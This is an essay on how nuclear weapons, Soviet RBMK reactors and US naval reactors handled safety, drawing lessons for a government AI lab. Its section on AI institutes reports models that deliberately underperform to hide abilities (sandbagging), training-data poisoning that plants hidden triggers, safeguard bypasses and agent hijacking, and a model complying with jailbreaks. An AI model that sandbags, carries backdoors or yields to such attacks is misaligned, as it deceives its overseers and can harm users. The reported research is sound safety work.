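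A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which squeezes the plutonium to start the nuclear explosion. A fire or crash could detonate that explosive at a single point. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation would not cause a nuclear explosion. Since 1968 the American standard has allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that the detonation would produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

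Los Alamos National Laboratory's *75 Years of Weapons Advances* (2019) traces the idea to the mid-1950s, when the physicist Harold Agnew visited an air base and was alarmed by how casually airmen handled the bombs. Tests gave puzzling results, and then a moratorium on nuclear testing began in October 1958. Los Alamos responded with small underground experiments that used too little nuclear material to explode. It ran the first in January 1960 and had answered the most urgent questions by April. The experiments revealed problems in some existing weapons, though *Hydronuclear experiments* notes that some design changes had to wait until full testing resumed at the end of 1961.

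None of that required a competing laboratory, but the case for rivalry is stronger for insensitive explosives, which resist fire and impact. Conventional explosive may detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or more. The National Academies credit competition with significant safety gains late in the Cold War, including a new insensitive explosive system and safer detonators. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its research on these explosives began in the 1950s and does not credit rivalry. Both accounts could be right, if one laboratory developed the material and competition pushed designers to use it. But neither source is neutral, because the National Academies relied largely on laboratory experts and their own committee members' experience, and Los Alamos was describing its own history.

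People outside the laboratories had more to do with the locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working without a code. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates these locks to the early 1960s, when the United States was placing weapons with its NATO allies. Members of Congress had toured European bases in 1960 and were worried by how few Americans guarded the bombs. President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in NATO countries in 1962.

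Before 1992, the laboratories reviewed each other's work infrequently and informally, mostly after failed tests. In one useful review, Los Alamos showed that a Livermore plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb could not work. Washington Monthly reports that Livermore mistakenly judged the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles, to be unsafe, though an official panel still had doubts about that warhead.

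### How long known remedies took

The panel reported to Congress in December 1990. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) contains the panel's unclassified findings, including dates for two important remedies.

| Remedy | Origin | First weapon to have it | Share of the stockpile at the start of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical system that prevents accidental arming | Developed in 1972 | 1977 | 52% |
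| Insensitive explosive | Research from the 1950s | 1979 | 25% |

The electrical system was fairly cheap and simple. It isolates the parts that detonate the warhead behind two independent switches, called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. In an accident, each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing wrongly, so the chance that both do is below one in a million. A weak link, such as a capacitor that fails in a fire, disables the weapon before the heat can make the strong links fail.

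Even so, the government did not begin to modify older weapons until 1984. An earlier presidential task group had found this delay "distressing" because the technical means had been available since 1973. Budgets gave priority to new weapons, and officials expected to retire many of the old ones.

The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. From 1974, people warned that a fire on the aircraft might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. Stevens lists a letter from that autumn in which Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft. The missile stayed on alert for another 16 years, until Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced its removal in June 1990, after the concerns had become public.

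The W88 warhead shows how safety could conflict with military performance. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for it because insensitive explosive, the safer kind, has only about two thirds of the energy per pound. Using the insensitive kind would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, shortening the range by perhaps 10%, or accepting a modestly smaller yield. In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported Cheney's assurance that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed". Seven months later, the panel asked for a national review of whether to keep producing the warhead in that form.

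By 1990 no accident with an American nuclear weapon had ever produced a nuclear yield, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But the panel learned that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown the older two-dimensional ones to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. Luck may therefore have played some part in the safety record.

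Having two laboratories did little to shorten these delays, because neither could take a missile off an aircraft. Someone from the military service that would use a weapon chaired the standing group that reviewed its safety. The Department of Energy, which shared responsibility for safety, had gone more than three years without a permanent holder of its senior nuclear weapons post. The panel wanted to keep two competing design teams, but also wanted "red teams" that would challenge every weapon's design and handling and report directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It said that in any dispute the burden should be to prove that a weapon was safe. By the mid-1990s most of the panel's concerns had gone away, though the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* attributes this partly to the retirement of old weapons.

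Secrecy hid much of this from the public. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer wrote in 1969 that one simple switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe, but his note did not become public until 2013. Stevens had to write his history in two versions, and he refers readers with clearance to the classified one for "the outcomes of certain contentious but classified events".

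Rivalry inside a government can also lapse. The National Academies found that the two laboratories had held no full design competition for the nuclear part of a warhead since testing stopped in 1992, although both still existed.

### The reactor at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. It was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often known as INSAG-7, describes what Soviet organisations had known about the design. The agency's safety advisers wrote the main text, and a commission that the Soviet regulator set up in 1990 wrote the longer of the two annexes.

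One of the two flaws that mattered most was that an RBMK's power rises when its cooling water boils. Steam absorbs fewer of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction than liquid water does, and the extra power makes more steam. Designers could have limited this effect with more highly enriched fuel and extra absorbers, but they wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

The other flaw was in the control rods, which operators insert to shut the reactor down. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water sat beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the lower core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so inserting the rods briefly increased the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go in. Later calculations showed that with very few rods already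 in the core, the shutdown system would have increased the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Soviet engineers had discovered nearly all of this years earlier.

| Year | What Soviet organisations learned or proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident at the Leningrad plant damaged an RBMK | The official explanation was a manufacturing defect |
| 1976 | The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system | Plants got one only after 1986 |
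| 1977 | The chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also insert short rods from below | Most reactors, including the one that exploded, never got the change |
| 1980 | The design institute listed conditions that made the reactor unstable | The study went into the safety analysis for later reactors |
| 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, and on the Chernobyl reactor itself, revealed the control-rod effect | The designer promised changes and made none |
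| 1984 | A government council approved a plan to bring older reactors closer to the safety rules | The plan ignored some of the most dangerous characteristics |

After the 1983 tests, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the control-rod flaw and said he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. The restrictions never came, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The common claim that the authorities hid the flaw from operators is therefore not quite accurate. Concealment better describes what happened after the Leningrad accident, because those in charge of the other plants did not learn its real causes. Chernobyl's staff knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought this was for balancing the power, and nobody had told them it affected whether the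 reactor could shut down safely.

No one had the independence to insist on repairs, either. The ministry in charge of the reactor's design also approved it, and until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of that ministry. The design broke the safety rules in force when Chernobyl's later reactors were built. The rules required the designers to list any violations, but they did not, so officially there were none and nobody had to compensate for them. The Soviet Union had other types of reactor, and planners picked one of them for Chernobyl in 1968, but they then switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. Having several designs gave no protection without an independent reviewer to compare their safety.

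The engineers announced their main remedies within a month and a half of the accident, which suggests that a lack of knowledge had not been the obstacle. They later installed emergency rods that took 2.5 seconds to insert.

Secrecy also delayed the correct diagnosis. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators. They admitted some design problems, and outside analysts suspected that the country had traded safety for lower running costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But the officials did not mention the control-rod effect. Western analysts had only the partial data released in Vienna, which they could not explain without an additional cause, and within about a year they proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, although a state organisation had known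 about it since 1983.

The regulator's commission had its own reasons to blame the designers. Its chairman told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who approved his inquiry had warned of serious political consequences. The IAEA's advisers did not accept the commission's whole case. They still thought the operators had shown very poor judgement, especially in changing the test on the spot, but they gave the design much more weight than they had in 1986.

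### Naval reactors

The US Navy also built reactors in secret under central control, with a far better record. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The programme reports that its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

Admirers of the Navy's reactor program usually credit its safety record to the system that Admiral Hyman Rickover created and ran until 1982. One office handled the design, construction, operation and disposal of every reactor, so the designers heard about faults from the people who ran the reactors. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself and kept his own inspectors in the shipyards. A 1982 executive order preserved the arrangement by giving the director an eight-year term and responsibility for safety in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. A director who serves that long will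 probably still be in office when a bad shortcut is discovered.

Central control and military discipline cannot be the whole explanation, because other programmes that had both did badly. In 1961 the cooling system on the Soviet submarine K-19 failed, fatally irradiating several of the crew, and a refuelling accident on another submarine killed ten people in 1985. The US Army had its own small reactor programme, and three men died when one of its reactors in Idaho exploded in January 1961.

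Rickover's programme stood out because its technical chief could refuse to let a reactor run, and because it had checks that he did not fully control. Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, designed the reactors. An independent civilian committee reviewed new designs, and examiners who reported to the fleet's commanders tested the crews. A ship whose crew failed could lose permission to operate its reactor until the crew improved.

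The programme is better evidence about using safety knowledge than about discovering it. For most of its history it refined one well-understood type of reactor, with as much money as it needed. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models. Still, even a secretive state programme can release work that outsiders need. This one developed the zirconium alloys that civilian reactors use around their fuel, and it published the technical details of Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, whose construction it led.

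### Government AI institutes

Governments now do AI safety research, mostly on companies' models. The largest such body is the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It has had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from leading companies and universities.

The institute publishes much of what it finds. In October 2025, it reported with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number needed was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on far more text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

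*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by the institute's researchers and outside colleagues, examined whether testers can catch a model that deliberately does badly. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms. This is close to the kind of research that companies have little commercial reason to fund, and the result was unflattering to a body whose main job is testing.

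The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. The testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Such a comparison depends on access to several companies' models.

The UK AI Security Institute also pays for other people's research. The Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million, had grown to £27 million by February 2026 and had chosen its first 60 projects. Part of the money comes from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A state monopoly lab would need a fund roughly like this one to support outside research on approaches it had rejected itself.

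The smaller American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It too began as an AI safety institute, with up to $10 million from Congress for its first full year, and lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. The following month its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

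In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is too large to dismiss, but CAISI's duties include promoting American AI, so it had an interest in this result that it would not have when comparing two American companies.

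China has no single institute of this kind. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. One of its members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. No model crossed the framework's red lines, though some reached a yellow zone, where stronger safeguards are needed. The laboratory also trains its own InternLM models and releases many of them. It is therefore the closest thing to a state lab that both builds models and publishes safety research, but it competes with many Chinese companies.

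These bodies show that governments can hire capable safety researchers and let them publish, but they are much weaker evidence about a monopoly. The British and American institutes have no model of their own to protect, and they benefit from comparing several developers. They also depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot block a release. If one government lab made every frontier model, an institute would have to judge its own government's flagship project, much as the Soviet nuclear regulator did.

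### What separated the good cases from the bad

| Feature | American warheads | Soviet RBMK reactors | American naval reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rivals | Two competing laboratories | Other reactor types, but no competing reviewer | Two design laboratories |
| Outside review | Occasional panels | None that was independent | Civilian committee and fleet examiners |
| Publication | Little | Little, and a misleading account of the 1975 accident | Some, mainly for civilian reactors |
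| Power to stop work for safety | Mostly with the military user | Regulator too weak | Strong, with the director |
| Result | Fast discovery, slow adoption | Early discovery, almost no adoption | Fast adoption, few accidents |

Three cases cannot prove which feature caused the outcomes, and hindsight makes it easy to see causes. Still, finding the dangers was rarely the main obstacle to safety. Rivals probably helped to find them, but the Soviet engineers found their reactor's flaws without any. The cases differed more in whether anyone outside the project heard about a danger and whether someone who took it seriously could stop the work.

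The evidence most strongly supports having a safety chief with that power, because this is the clearest difference between the naval programme and the other two. It is also the easiest feature to fake. The Soviet Union had a nuclear regulator and strict written rules, but the regulator approved a design that broke them. A safety chief whose career or budget depends on the project's managers would offer little more protection than that regulator did.

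Publication helped most when internal warnings had failed. Sandia's warnings about the SRAM-A missile had little effect for 16 years, but public disclosure led to its removal from alert within months. A state AI lab could not publish everything, but the 1990 panel showed a workable compromise. Its members had clearance to see the secret evidence, and they put the details of individual weapons in a classified section and gave Congress the rest in public.
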